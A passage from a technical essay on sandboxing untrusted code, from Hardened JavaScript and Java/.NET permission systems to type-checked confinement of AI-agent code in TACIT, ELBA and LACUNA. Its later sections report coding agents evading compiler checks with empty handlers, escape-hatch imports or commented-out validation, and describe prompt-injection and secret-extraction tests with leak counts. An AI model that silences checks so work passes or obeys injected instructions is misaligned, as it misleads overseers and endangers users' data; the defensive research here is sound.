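People close to the project disagree about how much SES slows scripts down. In *Caja performance recommendations*, Power (2020) asked whether a page could hold some 20 outside components. Reid answered that Caja's version of SES significantly slowed down scripts. Mark Miller, who had helped design both systems, replied that the overhead of the rebuilt SES was negligible. Neither gave figures. In later benchmarks of cryptographic code inside a MetaMask plug-in, most operations took about 3.25 times as long as they did natively. The tester suspected that the cause was freezing typed arrays, which hold raw numbers,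 but had not yet confirmed this. Scripts that don't work through large arrays may slow down much less.

SES has also had sandbox escapes. Agoric's *Realms-shim Security Updates* reported four critical bugs in September 2019. The fixes came out on October 2, and two more bugs were reported within the week. Warner (2019), in *Realms and Evaluator Shim Security*, announced that Agoric would replace the affected component with a smaller one. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Ses package* lists two later flaws. The 2023 flaw involved the `import` expression, which had also broken Caja. The 2025 flaw let plug-ins see certain variables of the surrounding page, so a bank key stored as a top-level `const` in a script would have been visible.

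If compartments were built into browsers, browser developers could account for them when adding features. Hardened JavaScript is still only a proposal to TC39, the committee that standardizes the language, so the library's maintainers have to keep up with every change.

| | Joe-E | Caja | Hardened JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing code | Mostly needs rewriting by hand | Automatic rewriting, later a restricted environment | Mostly runs unmodified, except shims |
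| Speed | Checks before the run, no timings published | Too slow for games | Disputed, about 3 times slower for some cryptography |
| Flaws found | None reported, though library taming is a known risk | Language features, library wrappers, HTML, browser bugs | Six bugs in 2019, others in 2023 and 2025 |

Joe-E's short list of known flaws is weak evidence that it is safer than Caja and SES. Those two protected email accounts and money, so attackers had far more reason to look for flaws in them.

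### Agents that write JavaScript

Cloudflare, which runs other companies' programs on its network, has built a similar agent platform. In its *Code Mode*, a model writes JavaScript that runs in a sandbox and can use only the tools that the developer provides. In Cloudflare's example, a program calls `codemode.getWeather` to look up the weather in London and, if it is sunny, calls `codemode.sendEmail` to email a team. The sandbox passes each call to the developer's software, which carries it out.

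The sandbox is an *isolate*, which has its own memory inside the JavaScript engine. Model-written code therefore can't tamper with the host program's built-ins, so nobody has to freeze them. But each tool call has to be sent out of the isolate as a message, whereas code in a compartment can share objects with its host directly.

In their talk *Why Eval++ Is the Next Great Compute Primitive*, Cloudflare engineers Pai and Carey (2026) present these sandboxes as capability-restricted. How much a sandbox restricts code depends on its tools. In the weather example, `sendEmail` accepts any address, so a prompt injection could make the model email a stranger. A developer could fix the recipient inside the tool, much as `getOrder` fixes the server.

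Cloudflare promotes the design mainly for its speed. According to *Sandboxing AI agents, 100x faster*, the company can create a new sandbox for every request, even at a million requests per second. Speed matters somewhat for security, because developers are tempted to reuse slow sandboxes for several tasks, which VentureBeat notes weakens isolation. But these are Cloudflare's own performance claims, and they don't show how well the sandbox withstands a hostile program.

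### What a frozen function may hide

In the SES example, the invoice program gets `matches` from the plug-in. The plug-in's code might return either of these functions:

```js
const plain = (invoice) => invoice.order !== "";
const leaky = (invoice) => { getOrder(invoice.total); return invoice.order !== ""; };
```

`leaky` sends each invoice's total to the order server, disguised as an order number. As with closures in ordinary Scala, the invoice program can't distinguish it from a function that doesn't leak. Hardening doesn't help, because `harden()` freezes a function's properties but not the variables it captured. npm's page shows a hardened object with a method that still increases a hidden counter.

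A reviewer who knows the compartment's endowments can conclude that `matches` holds at most `getOrder` and whatever the program passed to the plug-in later. That limit is the same for `plain` and `leaky`, and it gets harder to apply as functions move around. If the program passes `leaky` to another plug-in, that plug-in can trigger requests to the order server even though its own endowments don't include `getOrder`. Cornelissen and Balliu treat passing any object to a package as trusting the package and its dependencies with that object. Scala's capture checking would show the difference between `plain` and `leaky` in their types.

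Joe-E's types can express part of this distinction. If the interface for matching functions extends `Immutable`, the verifier accepts only objects whose fields all hold immutable data, so none of them can contain a network connection. Mettler and colleagues apply this to an image-decoding plug-in. It receives bytes and returns a bitmap, so the worst it can do is decode an image wrongly. For objects that do hold capabilities, Joe-E has nothing like a capture set. Programmers must document the most authority each type can convey, and reviewers must check that every subclass stays within it.

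## Why did programmers abandon or evade earlier checks in Java and .NET?

Joe-E restricts Java programs by hiding constructors such as `new File`. Java's own Security Manager left those constructors available and checked each use while the program ran. Microsoft built a similar system into .NET, its platform for C# and other languages. Java's developers and Microsoft have since withdrawn these systems. Java still has *checked exceptions*, a compile-time rule about which errors a method may raise, but many programmers write code to get around it. Because the rule works much like an effect system with a single kind of effect, and millions of people have used it, it is the best evidence of how programmers react when a compiler requires declarations.

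### Stack inspection in Java

The Security Manager dates from Java 1.0, when browsers ran small downloaded programs called applets. At first it gave local code every right and kept applets away from files and the network. According to OpenJDK's *JEP 411* (2021), in which Java's developers proposed withdrawing it, Java 1.2 replaced this division with separate permissions for each body of code. An administrator listed them in a policy file:

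```
grant codeBase "file:/app/invoices.jar" {
    permission java.io.FilePermission "/work/invoices/*", "read";
};
```

A single Java program could therefore contain code with different permissions, and the runtime needed a rule for what happens when one piece calls another. The rule is *stack inspection*. The *call stack* is the list of calls that have started but not yet finished. Number them f₁, f₂, …, fₙ, starting with the most recent, and write P(fᵢ) for the permissions of the code that fᵢ belongs to. An operation that needs the permission p may go ahead only if

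p ∈ P(f₁) ∩ P(f₂) ∩ … ∩ P(fₙ).

Every caller needs the permission, so code that may not read a file cannot get a more privileged library to read it instead.

Sometimes that is too strict. Mullan and Buckley, in *JEP 486*, give the example of a program that has no permission to read files but asks Java for the current local time. To answer, the `java.time` library has to read Java's own time-zone file. The library therefore reads it inside a call to `doPrivileged`, which ends the inspection at the code that made that call. If the invoice program asks for the time to date a log entry, the stack looks like this:

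| Code on the stack, most recent first | May it read the file? | Ordinary call | Inside `doPrivileged` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java's file library | Yes | Passes | Passes |
| `java.time` | Yes | Passes | Passes, and the inspection ends |
| `payInvoices` | No | Java refuses the read | Not inspected |
| `main` | No | Not reached | Not inspected |

The call is safe because `java.time` determines which file is used. If the library's caller could supply the file name, `doPrivileged` would make it a confused deputy like Tymshare's compiler.

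Stack inspection also ignores code that has already finished. Suppose `matches` has no permission to write files. If it tries to write one, Java blocks it. But if it returns a false answer or a doctored file name and the invoice program acts on it, the inspection passes because `matches` is no longer on the stack.

### Why Java's developers gave it up

Writing a correct policy was very hard. A developer who wanted only to confine file reading to one folder also had to permit every other sensitive operation that the program and its libraries needed, because turning on the Security Manager blocked any that the policy didn't list. Developers had to find these operations without good tools for inferring the permissions. The inspection rule made the list longer. If a payment library needed to read a certificate file, the invoice program that called it needed the same permission, unless the library's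 author had used `doPrivileged` correctly. OpenJDK reports that application developers often granted `AllPermission`, which allows everything.

The inspections were also slow enough that Java left the Security Manager off by default for programs started from the command line. That gave library authors little reason to support it.

Java's own developers, however, could not ignore the permission checks. Java 1.0 had eight core packages, but by the time of the withdrawal more than 1,000 library methods had to check permissions and more than 1,200 had to raise their own privileges, as `java.time` does. Mullan and Buckley write that the library team reviewed every change to any of these methods. Permissions also interacted in unexpected ways, so a series of individually harmless operations could together do something that should have needed a stronger permission.

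Meanwhile, the threat had changed. Browsers had stopped running applets, and the Security Manager could not address 19 of the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses on a 2020 industry list. Many of those 19 involve trusted code processing malicious data using rights it legitimately has.

Java 17 deprecated the Security Manager in 2021 and printed a warning whenever a program turned it on. The warnings caused hardly any discussion, which Mullan and Buckley take as a sign that few people used the Security Manager. Several projects, including the web server Tomcat, dropped support for it. Since JDK 24, released in 2025, programs cannot start with the Security Manager enabled. Mullan and Buckley recommend containers and operating-system sandboxes instead.

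Their statement that most of the remaining users "blindly grant all permissions to their code" is based on the team's experience rather than a count, and the team wanted to remove a feature that was a burden to maintain. But independent research found similar problems. Coker, Maass and colleagues studied open-source Java applications in *Evaluating the Flexibility of the Java Sandbox* (2015) and found that developers regularly misunderstood or misused the security mechanisms, and that harmless programs needed only part of the sandbox's flexibility. Attack programs behaved differently, for example by switching the Security Manager off. Two simple rules, one against changing the Security Manager and one against gaining privileges, stopped a representative share of recent exploits without breaking the harmless applications. A less flexible system might therefore have been both safer and easier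 to maintain.

Firmstone objected to the withdrawal on the grounds of least privilege in *Why JEP 411 Will Have a Negative Impact on Java Security*. A container can limit the invoice program as a whole, but it cannot give `matches` fewer rights than the code that calls it.

### Evidence, policy, Demand and Assert in .NET

Microsoft's version was called *Code Access Security*. It gave permissions to *assemblies*, the compiled files that make up a .NET program, in three steps. Box, in *Security in .NET*, describes them as they stood in 2002:

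1. When .NET loaded an assembly, it collected *evidence* of where the code came from. Four of the seven built-in types concerned its location, such as its web address or whether it came from the local disk. Two identified its author, and one was a hash, a short fingerprint of the file's contents.
2. A *policy* turned the evidence into permissions. There were four policies, for the enterprise, the machine, the user and the application, and an assembly got only the permissions that all four allowed.
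3. Before a sensitive operation, the library called `Demand`, which inspected the stack as Java does.

By default, only the machine policy made distinctions. It trusted code from the local disk completely and gave code from elsewhere much less.

An article in MSDN Magazine shows why `Demand` had to inspect every caller. Alice installs a file-access component on her computer, so .NET gives it full trust. She then visits a hostile website, whose downloaded code calls that component to open her private documents. The article calls this a *luring attack*. `Demand` finds the downloaded code on the stack and blocks the request.

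The inspection would also stop the same code from using a component that only adds lines to one error log. The log component could call `Assert`, .NET's counterpart to `doPrivileged`, to use its own file permission regardless of its callers' permissions. The article points out that callers could then write false error messages or fill the disk, and it recommends that colleagues review every use of `Assert`.

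Checking permissions when an object is created also left a gap. If trusted code opened a file and passed it to untrusted code, the system did not check permissions again. The open file had become a capability, but the system did not track it as one.

### A denial that did nothing

.NET also let code give up permissions before it called something it didn't trust. Suppose the invoice program used `Deny` to refuse file access and then called `matches`, which someone had installed on the local disk. Because .NET trusted local code fully, `matches` could assert file access:

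| Code on the stack, most recent first | What it did | Effect on a demand for file access |
|---|---|---|
| .NET's file library | Called `Demand` | The inspection begins |
| `matches` | Called `Assert` | The inspection ends and the demand succeeds |
| `payInvoices` | Called `Deny` | The inspection never gets this far |

The `Deny` in `payInvoices` would have misled a reviewer. Each call could also hold only one set of denied permissions, so denying access to one folder and then to another left the first folder accessible.

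Microsoft's *Security Changes in the .NET Framework 4* lists similar problems with the permission requests that developers could attach to an assembly. `RequestRefuse` listed the permissions an assembly should not have, so it did not cover any that the developer forgot or that Microsoft added later. Java developers had complained that their policies could not express "everything except reading files", but Microsoft's experience suggests that this option would not have helped them much. `RequestOptional` silently refused any permission the developer left out. If an application was not granted every permission listed under `RequestMinimum`, its users got an error message that did not explain how to fix the problem.

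### Microsoft's retreat

.NET's default security policy caused trouble for honest developers. Someone would write a program, test it on their own computer and put it on a shared network drive, where it failed for everyone else because .NET gave programs run from the network fewer permissions. Microsoft's *Security Policy in the v4 CLR* admits that this restriction added no security, because an attacker could avoid every check by writing the program in native code.

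Microsoft first relaxed the rule for network drives. In .NET Framework 4, it then turned off machine-wide policy, so programs ran with full trust when people started them directly. It also made `Deny` raise an error. Applications that hosted other people's code could still sandbox it, using a simpler division between code that could do privileged things, such as calling native code, and code that could not.

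Microsoft's *Code Access Security Policy Compatibility and Migration* now advises against using Code Access Security, the .NET sandbox, as a security boundary, especially for code of unknown origin. The sandbox does not exist in .NET 5 or later, and Microsoft no longer fixes security bugs in the old version.

The old declarations can still appear in source code, but Microsoft's *SYSLIB0003* says that in .NET 5 and later, every demand for one of these permissions succeeds and the runtime ignores attributes that deny or restrict them. The compiler issues a warning, which developers can switch off. A method may therefore contain a line that forbids file access and still have full file access. Java is safer in this respect because a program that requires the Security Manager won't start.

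### How checked exceptions spread through a program

The Security Manager and Code Access Security kept their policies outside the code and enforced them at run time. Checked exceptions are instead part of a method's declaration, and the compiler checks them. *How Developers Use Exception Handling in Java?* explains Java's *catch or specify* rule, under which a method must either catch any checked exception its code may raise or list it after the word `throws`. The rule exempts serious failures of the environment and unchecked exceptions, which usually signal programming errors.

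Suppose the bank's library offers this method:

```java
Receipt pay(Invoice inv) throws BankException
```

The method `payInvoices` calls `pay`, `closeMonth` calls `payInvoices`, and neither catches the exception, so both have to declare `throws BankException`. Now the bank introduces payment limits, and the next version of its library reads:

```java
Receipt pay(Invoice inv) throws BankException, LimitException
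```

If `LimitException` isn't a subtype of `BankException`, `payInvoices` no longer compiles. Its author can catch the new exception or add it to the declaration. Adding it to the declaration breaks `closeMonth`, and so on up the call chain until a method catches the exception. Other companies that use the library have to do the same work.

*The Trouble with Checked Exceptions* (Venners and Eckel, 2003) is an interview with Anders Hejlsberg, the chief designer of C#, about why he left checked exceptions out of the language. One of his two objections was versioning, because declaring a new exception in a method can stop its callers from compiling. Venners suggested that a new exception breaks the callers anyway, whether or not the compiler reports it. Hejlsberg replied that most callers don't care which exceptions pass through them, because one general handler near the top of the program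 reports the error and carries on.

His other objection was about scale. If a program uses four or five subsystems and each can raise up to ten exceptions, a method near the top of the call chain may have to declare 40. Combining two such programs can double that to 80. Programmers then write `throws Exception`, which covers everything, or catch the exception and do nothing.

This growth is additive by Hejlsberg's own figures, although he called it exponential. Like an effect set, a `throws` list is a union, so it can never contain more exceptions than the program has. James Gosling, Java's creator, told Venners (2003), in *Failure and Exceptions*, that he had almost never seen the problem in large systems. He said declarations nearly always listed no exceptions or one, and even three to five was a lot. Programmers can keep them short by declaring a general type such as `IOException`, or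 by wrapping a low-level exception in one that makes sense to the caller. Both men spoke from experience, and neither gave data.

### Why lambdas made it worse

In 2014, Java 8 added *lambdas*, short functions that programmers write in place and pass to other methods. The obvious way to pay every invoice now fails to compile:

```java
invoices.forEach(inv -> pay(inv));   // rejected: BankException
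```

The parameter of `forEach` has a type whose method declares no checked exceptions, so no function passed to it may raise one. The usual workaround hides the exception in an unchecked one:

```java
invoices.forEach(inv -> {
    try { pay(inv); }
    catch (BankException e) { throw new RuntimeException(e); }
});
```

The surrounding method can still fail because of the bank, but its signature no longer has to declare this. *Safer Exceptions for Scala* (Odersky, Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues, 2021) calls this lack of polymorphism the main problem with Java's design. `forEach` needs a type that lets it raise whatever its argument raises, as the effect variable μ does for `map`. Java allows a type parameter for exceptions, but programmers rarely use it because it makes every signature longer.

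### What programmers wrote in their handlers

In *Examining Programmer Practices for Locally Handling Exceptions*, Kery, Le Goues and Myers analyzed 12.3 million `catch` blocks from Java projects on GitHub. They excluded test code, where catching every exception is often reasonable.

- 12.4% of the blocks were empty.
- 10% printed a technical trace of the error and did nothing else. Popular editors such as Eclipse insert exactly this code by default.
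- At least 10% only wrote to a log, and another 5% only returned from the method.
- 26% of the exceptions that programmers caught were plain `Exception`, the general type that includes every checked exception.

*Java Exception Handling* (Wilson, 2016) summarizes another study from the same conference, by Nakshatri, Hegde and Thandra, in which 20% of handlers did nothing and 84% caught `Exception` or the even broader `Throwable`. The two studies' figures for catch-all handlers are too far apart to give a reliable rate, but both found many. Asaduzzaman and colleagues examined 274,000 projects and found that catch-all handlers were the most common bad practice, followed by empty handlers. The most experienced developers, measured by contributions, had the highest counts for most of the bad practices.

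Here is what an empty handler can do to the invoice program:

```java
for (Invoice inv : invoices) {
    try { pay(inv); } catch (Exception e) { }
    log.append(inv.number());
}
```

If the bank refuses a payment, the program ignores the refusal and logs the invoice as paid. The compiler accepts this and no longer requires a `throws` clause, so a caller can't tell from the method's signature that a payment might fail.

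None of these counts proves that the rule caused the bad handlers. The GitHub data ranges from large projects to student homework, and the researchers did not compare Java with a language without the rule. Kery and colleagues also read 50 of the handlers that caught `Exception`. Many surrounded a call to a web server or a database, where a programmer may reasonably want to treat all failures alike.

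Gosling's defense is that Java programmers at least have to ignore an error deliberately, by writing an empty catch block. In C, a function that fails to open a file returns −1, and if the programmer forgets to check for it, the program goes on to read from a file that isn't there. Empty blocks help reviewers, because a tool can find all of them but cannot easily find every forgotten check. Gosling also disagreed with Hejlsberg about where to handle errors. A programmer can judge whether a backup copy would do when writing the code that opens the file, but not when writing a general handler far away. Even Hejlsberg saw "tremendous value in knowing what exceptions can get thrown" and suggested analysis tools that warn about uncaught ones.

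Exceptions are only partly comparable to payments and network requests, because a programmer can remove an exception from a method's type by catching it, which takes one line and is often the right thing to do. Removing `Network` from the type of a function that uploads a file requires an effect handler. If the developer doesn't give the agent access to the handlers, its remaining ways around the check are a broad declaration or an escape hatch.

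Hejlsberg's versioning objection is much weaker here for the same reason. If an update to `matches` adds a network request, the callers do care, and the program's owner wants compilation to fail.

### Three repairs

Inference spares programmers from writing most effect annotations. Koka's compiler infers that a function may throw, so when a library adds an exception, callers without a written limit on their effects need no edits. The program still won't compile if a function's written limit excludes the exception, but the outermost function may be the only one with such a limit. Effect polymorphism solves the problem with `forEach` but makes types longer.

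Odersky and colleagues solve it in Scala without changing `map` at all. They treat the right to throw an exception as a capability, which the compiler passes around as a hidden argument:

```scala
def check(inv: Invoice): Invoice throws OverLimit =
  if inv.amount <= 50 then inv else throw OverLimit()

def checkAll(batch: List[Invoice]): List[Invoice] =
  try batch.map(inv => check(inv))
  catch case ex: OverLimit => Nil
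```

The `throws` clause gives `check` an extra parameter of type `CanThrow[OverLimit]`. The `try` block creates a value of that type because it has a handler for `OverLimit`, and the lambda captures the value from the enclosing scope. `map` accepts the lambda because an ordinary Scala function may capture any capability. The extra arguments exist only during compilation, so they add no run-time overhead. Without the `try` block or a `throws` clause of its own, `checkAll` would not compile.

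In the 2021 version, a function created inside the `try` block could escape the block and throw later, when no handler remained. Capture checking prevents this, as it prevents an account opened for one block from escaping that block. The system still does not cover unchecked exceptions.

The design also has an escape hatch. Importing `canThrowAny` gives a whole file the right to throw any exception, so that programmers can convert old code gradually. Odersky and colleagues call this cheating and say that programmers should remove the import afterward. But the compiler's own error message lists the import, after the proper repairs, as something that "might fix the problem".

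### Which causes remain when a model writes the code?

| Cause of failure | Where it occurred | When a model writes the code |
|---|---|---|
| Policies were hard to write | Security Manager, .NET | Easier to write, still hard to judge |
| Upkeep cost too much | Security Manager | Remains for the language's developers |
| Few people used the checks | Security Manager | An agent platform can require them |
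| Other code escaped the checks | .NET | Remains |
| Declarations lacked polymorphism | Checked exceptions | Remains in Java, solved in newer languages |
| Programmers could silence the compiler | Checked exceptions | Remains, and retries may make it worse |

Tedium was a large obstacle for human programmers, but it is a much smaller one for a model, which can add `LimitException` to forty declarations or draft a policy file from a library's documentation. This doesn't similarly reduce the work for whoever reads the result. Granting `AllPermission` is still the quickest way to make a failing program run, so a model that has to produce a running program has the same reason to do it as a person.

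Java's Security Manager was little used partly because it was off by default and people had to choose to turn it on. A company that runs agents can require declarations by rejecting any new program that lacks them. It cannot reject libraries as easily, and it still depends on someone to label them carefully.

Silencing the compiler is the most serious cause that remains. Agent systems commonly send rejected code back to the model with the error messages. In *LACUNA*, the software adds these messages to the original prompt and asks the model again, up to a set number of attempts. Such a loop accepts the first program that compiles, which may be a corrected one or one with a broader declaration, an empty handler or a forbidden import. If the compiler sent Scala's message about missing exception capabilities, the prompt would contain the line that turns the check off.

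Agents do sometimes take such shortcuts. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), a catalog of failures by coding assistants, includes 13 incidents of what it calls "evasive repair". It also describes an agent that removed a type error by commenting out the validation code and leaving a note to finish it later. A catalog of incidents cannot show how often this happens.

Tests may miss an empty `catch` block that an agent adds to satisfy the compiler. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) examined 4,882 code changes that five coding agents had submitted to Java and Python projects. Only about half of the changes to testable code came with changes to the tests. Error-handling code was the least tested, and tests never ran up to 86% of it in Java and up to 81% in Python. An empty `catch` block could therefore stay in a project until it hid a real error, such as a failed payment.

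A developer can close most of these routes by fixing the declaration before the model starts, as Zhou and colleagues do, and by compiling in a safe subset that rejects escape hatches. The loop must then be able to fail, because a task that needs the network should never succeed in a program without the network capability. When the attempts run out, *LACUNA* raises an exception with the compiler's last messages. Programmers can misuse this exception like any other. A `try` block around one agent call also catches failures from agent calls nested inside it, so a careless handler could hide the compiler errors. *LACUNA* therefore also offers `agentSafe`, which returns the failure as an ordinary value for the caller to handle immediately.

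## How do type checkers confine code written by AI agents?

An agent cannot loosen a declaration that someone else fixed before the agent started. Three systems from 2026 apply this rule to programs a model has just written. TACIT is a Scala system from Odersky and colleagues at the Swiss university EPFL, and ELBA is a Haskell system from Zhou and colleagues at the University of California San Diego. *LACUNA*, also from EPFL, describes a way to insert model-written code into a Scala program while the program runs.

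### Generate, check, run

All three systems use the same loop. Here Γ is the list of names the model's program may use, with their types, and T is the type the program must have.

1. The software gives the model the task and a description of Γ and T.
2. The model writes a program p.
3. The compiler checks whether Γ ⊢ p : T.
4. If the check fails, the software returns the compiler's errors to the model, which writes a new p.
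5. If the check succeeds, the software runs p and returns the result.

In ELBA and LACUNA, the surrounding program determines both Γ and T. TACIT accepts programs of any type, so only Γ, which is its library, limits what they can do. *Modularizing Reasoning about AI Capabilities via Abstract Dijkstra Monads* (Omar, Ferris and Madhavapeddy) had proposed a similar check for the Bastion system in 2024.

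Γ and T stay the same on every attempt, so the model gains no new permissions by trying again. Suppose its first version of the invoice program tries to email the accountant, but Γ contains no function for sending email. The compiler reports an unknown name, and the model has to leave the email out or abandon the task.

### TACIT's threat model and scopes

TACIT is for agents whose main model runs on another company's servers and may be working for an attacker. Such a model might read confidential data and send it over the network, copy it to an unprotected file or bring it into its conversation, where the model's provider can see it. Odersky and colleagues also want to protect honest agents from hostile text in files, web pages and tool results. TACIT cannot stop an agent from believing such text, but any code the agent writes afterward still has to pass the type check.

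Existing agents such as Claude Code can connect to TACIT through MCP. TACIT checks only the Scala programs that agents submit to it, so an agent that keeps its built-in shell can bypass it. The instructions in the project's code repository, lampepfl's *TACIT*, therefore recommend turning off the agent's built-in shell, file and network tools.

The agent's code then asks for rights one block at a time:

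```scala
requestFileSystem("/work/invoices") {
  val text = access("acme-march.txt").read()
  requestNetwork(Set("bank.example")) {
    httpPost("https://bank.example/pay", paymentFor(text))
  }
}
```

A third function, `requestExecPermission`, does the same for external commands. The compiler stops each permission from leaving its block, and the library checks the actual paths, hosts and commands at run time.

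The agent chose the folder and the host in this example, so something outside its code has to limit what it can ask for. The project's October 2026 documentation, which Glama's *TACIT* page reproduces, lets whoever operates the server set an outer limit on each kind of request. The defaults differ a great deal:

| Request | What the agent can get if the operator sets no limit |
|---|---|
| Folder | Anything inside the server's working directory |
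| Command | Anything except a built-in list of risky commands |
| Network host | Any host that the agent names |

### A wrapper for confidential data

Scopes alone do not protect secrets, because an agent may legitimately need both to read a confidential file and to use the network. Neither action breaks a rule, and an operating-system sandbox would permit both, but the program leaks the secret if it sends data from the file over the network.

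TACIT therefore returns the contents of protected files in a wrapper named `Classified`. The agent's code can work on the contents only through operations such as this one:

```scala
trait Classified[+T]:
  def map[U](op: T -> U): Classified[U]
```

The plain arrow means that `op` must be pure. The result comes back in a new wrapper. For example:

```scala
val key = readClassified("secrets/bank-key.txt")
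key.map(k => k.trim)              // accepted
key.map { k => println(k); k }    // rejected: printing needs a capability
```

The agent can't get around this by calling `requestNetwork` inside `map`, because opening a scope also needs a capability. If the agent prints `key`, it sees only `Classified(****)`, while the real text goes to a separate output for the user. In a session with several programs, the rights from a `request` block end with the block, but a wrapped value stays wrapped as long as it exists.

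Pure functions are enough for simple edits such as trimming a key. For tasks they can't do, such as summarizing a contract, TACIT provides a function named `chat`. It sends the wrapped text to a second model that the operator trusts, such as one on a local machine, and wraps the reply. The agent can then give the user the summary without reading it.

### The safety test

Odersky and colleagues tested the wrapper on a sample software project with a folder of API keys, a database and confidential documents. They paired 12 ordinary tasks, such as listing the endpoints in a README file, with 10 planted instructions that tried to extract secrets. In another 11 tasks, the user was the attacker. Five asked for the secrets outright, and six used a pretext, such as an administrator needing to replace credentials in an emergency.

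Two models each ran all 131 trials twice, once with the secrets wrapped and once with them in plain text. A trial counted as a leak if any secret appeared in the agent's output.

| Model | Trials | Leaks, wrapped | Leaks, plain text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 120 with planted instructions | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 malicious requests | 0 | 2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 120 with planted instructions | 0 | 3 |
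| MiniMax M2.5 | 11 malicious requests | 0 | 8 |

With the wrapper, no trial leaked secrets. Without it, 98.5% of Sonnet's trials and 91.6% of MiniMax's were free of leaks. Ten of the 13 leaks came from the 11 malicious requests, which made up less than a tenth of the trials. On those requests, MiniMax avoided leaks only 27.3% of the time. The overall percentages therefore depend heavily on how many malicious requests the researchers included.

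Two models are too few to show how often agents would leak secrets without the wrapper. The absence of leaks with the wrapper depends less on the choice of model, because the compiler rejects a leaking program whichever model wrote it. But a fixed list of prompts is a weak test of the compiler and library, since neither model was searching systematically for bugs in them. Biały and Warchoł (2026), in *Making the AI agents safe with Scala*, mention tougher exercises that used frontier AI to find exploits against TACIT. The security score also counted only secrets that appeared in the output, so an agent that overwrote a key without revealing it would still have scored as secure.

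### ELBA's bibliography agent

With ELBA, a developer writes the whole application in Haskell and calls one function wherever a model should supply code:

```haskell
agent :: Defs -> Prompt -> t
```

`Defs` lists the functions and types that the model may use. The type `t` is whatever the surrounding program needs at that point, and the compiler can often infer it. For the agent that may write only bibliography entries from DBLP, the developer sets `t` to `BibIO ()` and offers three functions, simplified here:

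```haskell
dblpSearch      :: String -> BibIO [DOI]
dblpFetchBib    :: DOI -> BibIO (Trusted Bib)
appendToBibFile :: Trusted Bib -> BibIO ()
```

The `BibIO` type stops the agent from using Haskell's general file-writing function, but the agent could still pass an invented entry to `appendToBibFile`. The type `Trusted Bib` prevents this because the library keeps the constructor of `Trusted` private, so `Trusted Bib` values can come only from `dblpFetchBib`. The agent's program can still sort and filter the entries it fetches.

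Zhou and colleagues compared the ELBA agent with an ordinary one on 100 computer science topics, using Claude Sonnet 5 for both. The ordinary agent had a web search tool and wrote its own citations. It got the authors, the year or the DOI (a paper's permanent identifier) wrong in 19 of 1,002 citations. The ELBA agent made no such mistakes in 925 citations. Because only the ELBA agent had the DBLP library, the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of the types from the benefit of a good source. The types also don't prevent the agent from citing a real paper on the wrong subject.

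ELBA's file library protects its `Path` type in the same way. The developer starts the agent's program with `evalRIO`, which takes the name of a folder and gives the program a `Path` value for it. The program can then narrow that value with the operator `//`:

```haskell
copyInput :: Path -> RIO ()
copyInput root = do
  contents <- readRIO (root // "input.txt")
  writeRIO (root // "output.txt") contents
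```

The compiler guarantees that every path in the program derives from one the developer granted, and the library checks at run time that each path stays inside the folder. The type doesn't name the folder, so a reviewer has to look at the call to `evalRIO` to find out which folder `root` is.

### Why a sub-agent cannot exceed its parent

An ELBA agent writes a complete program before it has seen any search results. If it needs to look at some first, its program can fetch them and call `agent` again:

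```haskell
do hits <- dblpSearch "differential privacy"
   bib  <- dblpFetchBib (head hits)
   agent bibLib ("Continue the search. First result: " ++ show bib)
```

The model that answers the inner call sees the fetched entry and writes the rest of the program. Its code also has to pass the type checker, and Haskell works out the required type from the position of the call. Every step in this block must be a `BibIO` computation, so the sub-agent's program must have type `BibIO ()` too. A parent that asked for a sub-agent of type `IO ()`, which could write any file, would fail its own type check. In terms of effects, the rule is

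ε(sub-agent) ⊆ ε(parent),

and it holds at every level, however many sub-agents start others.

Suppose an attacker puts a hostile instruction in the title of a paper in DBLP. The sub-agent reads the title and may obey it, but it can still only search DBLP, fetch entries and append real ones to the file.

A parent can also give a sub-agent fewer rights than its own. For example, a parent that only needs to check whether a result is relevant can request a `Bool`, and the sub-agent's program then can't have any effects. But the parent doesn't have to do this, and its own program is written by an untrusted model, so a developer who wants sub-agents to have less access than their parent must build that restriction into the library.

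### LACUNA's typed holes

A *typed hole* is a gap in a program where the programmer has stated the type of the missing code but not written it. In *LACUNA*, a model fills the hole when the program reaches it:

```scala
val receipt: Receipt = agent("Pay Acme 100 euros for the March order")
```

The prompt contains the task, the expected type `Receipt`, the source code around the hole, and the variables and parameters available there. The compiler then checks the model's answer as though a programmer had typed it at that spot. Suppose the model returns this:

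```scala
payAcme.pay(100)
"paid"
```

The last line is text, not a `Receipt`, so the compiler rejects the answer. LACUNA therefore runs none of the answer's statements, and a retry starts from an unchanged state. In Python, the payment would go through before the program detected the mistake, and a retry could pay Acme again.

This protection covers only errors the compiler can detect. If the bank refuses a second payment during the run, the first is not undone. A program can also fail partway through when the model's answer contains another hole, because LACUNA fills that hole only when execution reaches it. For example, an answer could pay Acme and then ask for a summary. If the model never produced a summary that compiled, the program would fail after making the payment.

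The model's code can use only the capabilities in scope at the hole it fills. It can pay Acme if `payAcme` is in scope, for example, but it cannot contact a server unless a network capability is in scope. A developer can grant different capabilities in different blocks, such as read-only access to a file in one and network access in the next. These limits hold only if the developer turns on capture checking and safe mode. Otherwise, the model's code could use Java's ordinary file functions or start another program.

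Scopes normally grow as holes nest. A hole inside the model's answer can use everything that the outer hole could, along with any values and capabilities the answer has introduced since. To narrow the scope, a developer can put the call in a separate function:

```scala
def subAgent[T](prompt: String): T = agent[T](prompt)
```

Code written for this hole can use the prompt and the file's top-level definitions, but none of the caller's local variables.

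The EPFL researchers tested the mechanism without a model, using about 400 pairs of surrounding code and inserted code. The compiler accepted all the valid pairs and rejected all the faulty ones. A few attacks succeeded in separate tests with hostile instructions. This is consistent with the researchers' warning that a model can misuse a capability its task needs.

### Can a reviewer read the interface instead?

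The three systems divide the work differently:

| | TACIT | ELBA | LACUNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the limits | Library authors and the server's operator | The application's developer | The developer of the surrounding program |
| What the agent's code can choose | Folders, hosts and commands within the operator's limits | Paths inside the granted folder, narrower types for sub-agents | Types and scopes of nested holes |
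| What has to be correct besides the compiler and runtime | The capability library, the trusted model | Modules with private constructors | The surrounding program |
| What a reviewer reads | The library's signatures and the server's settings | The required type and the functions on offer | All the code whose names are visible in the hole |

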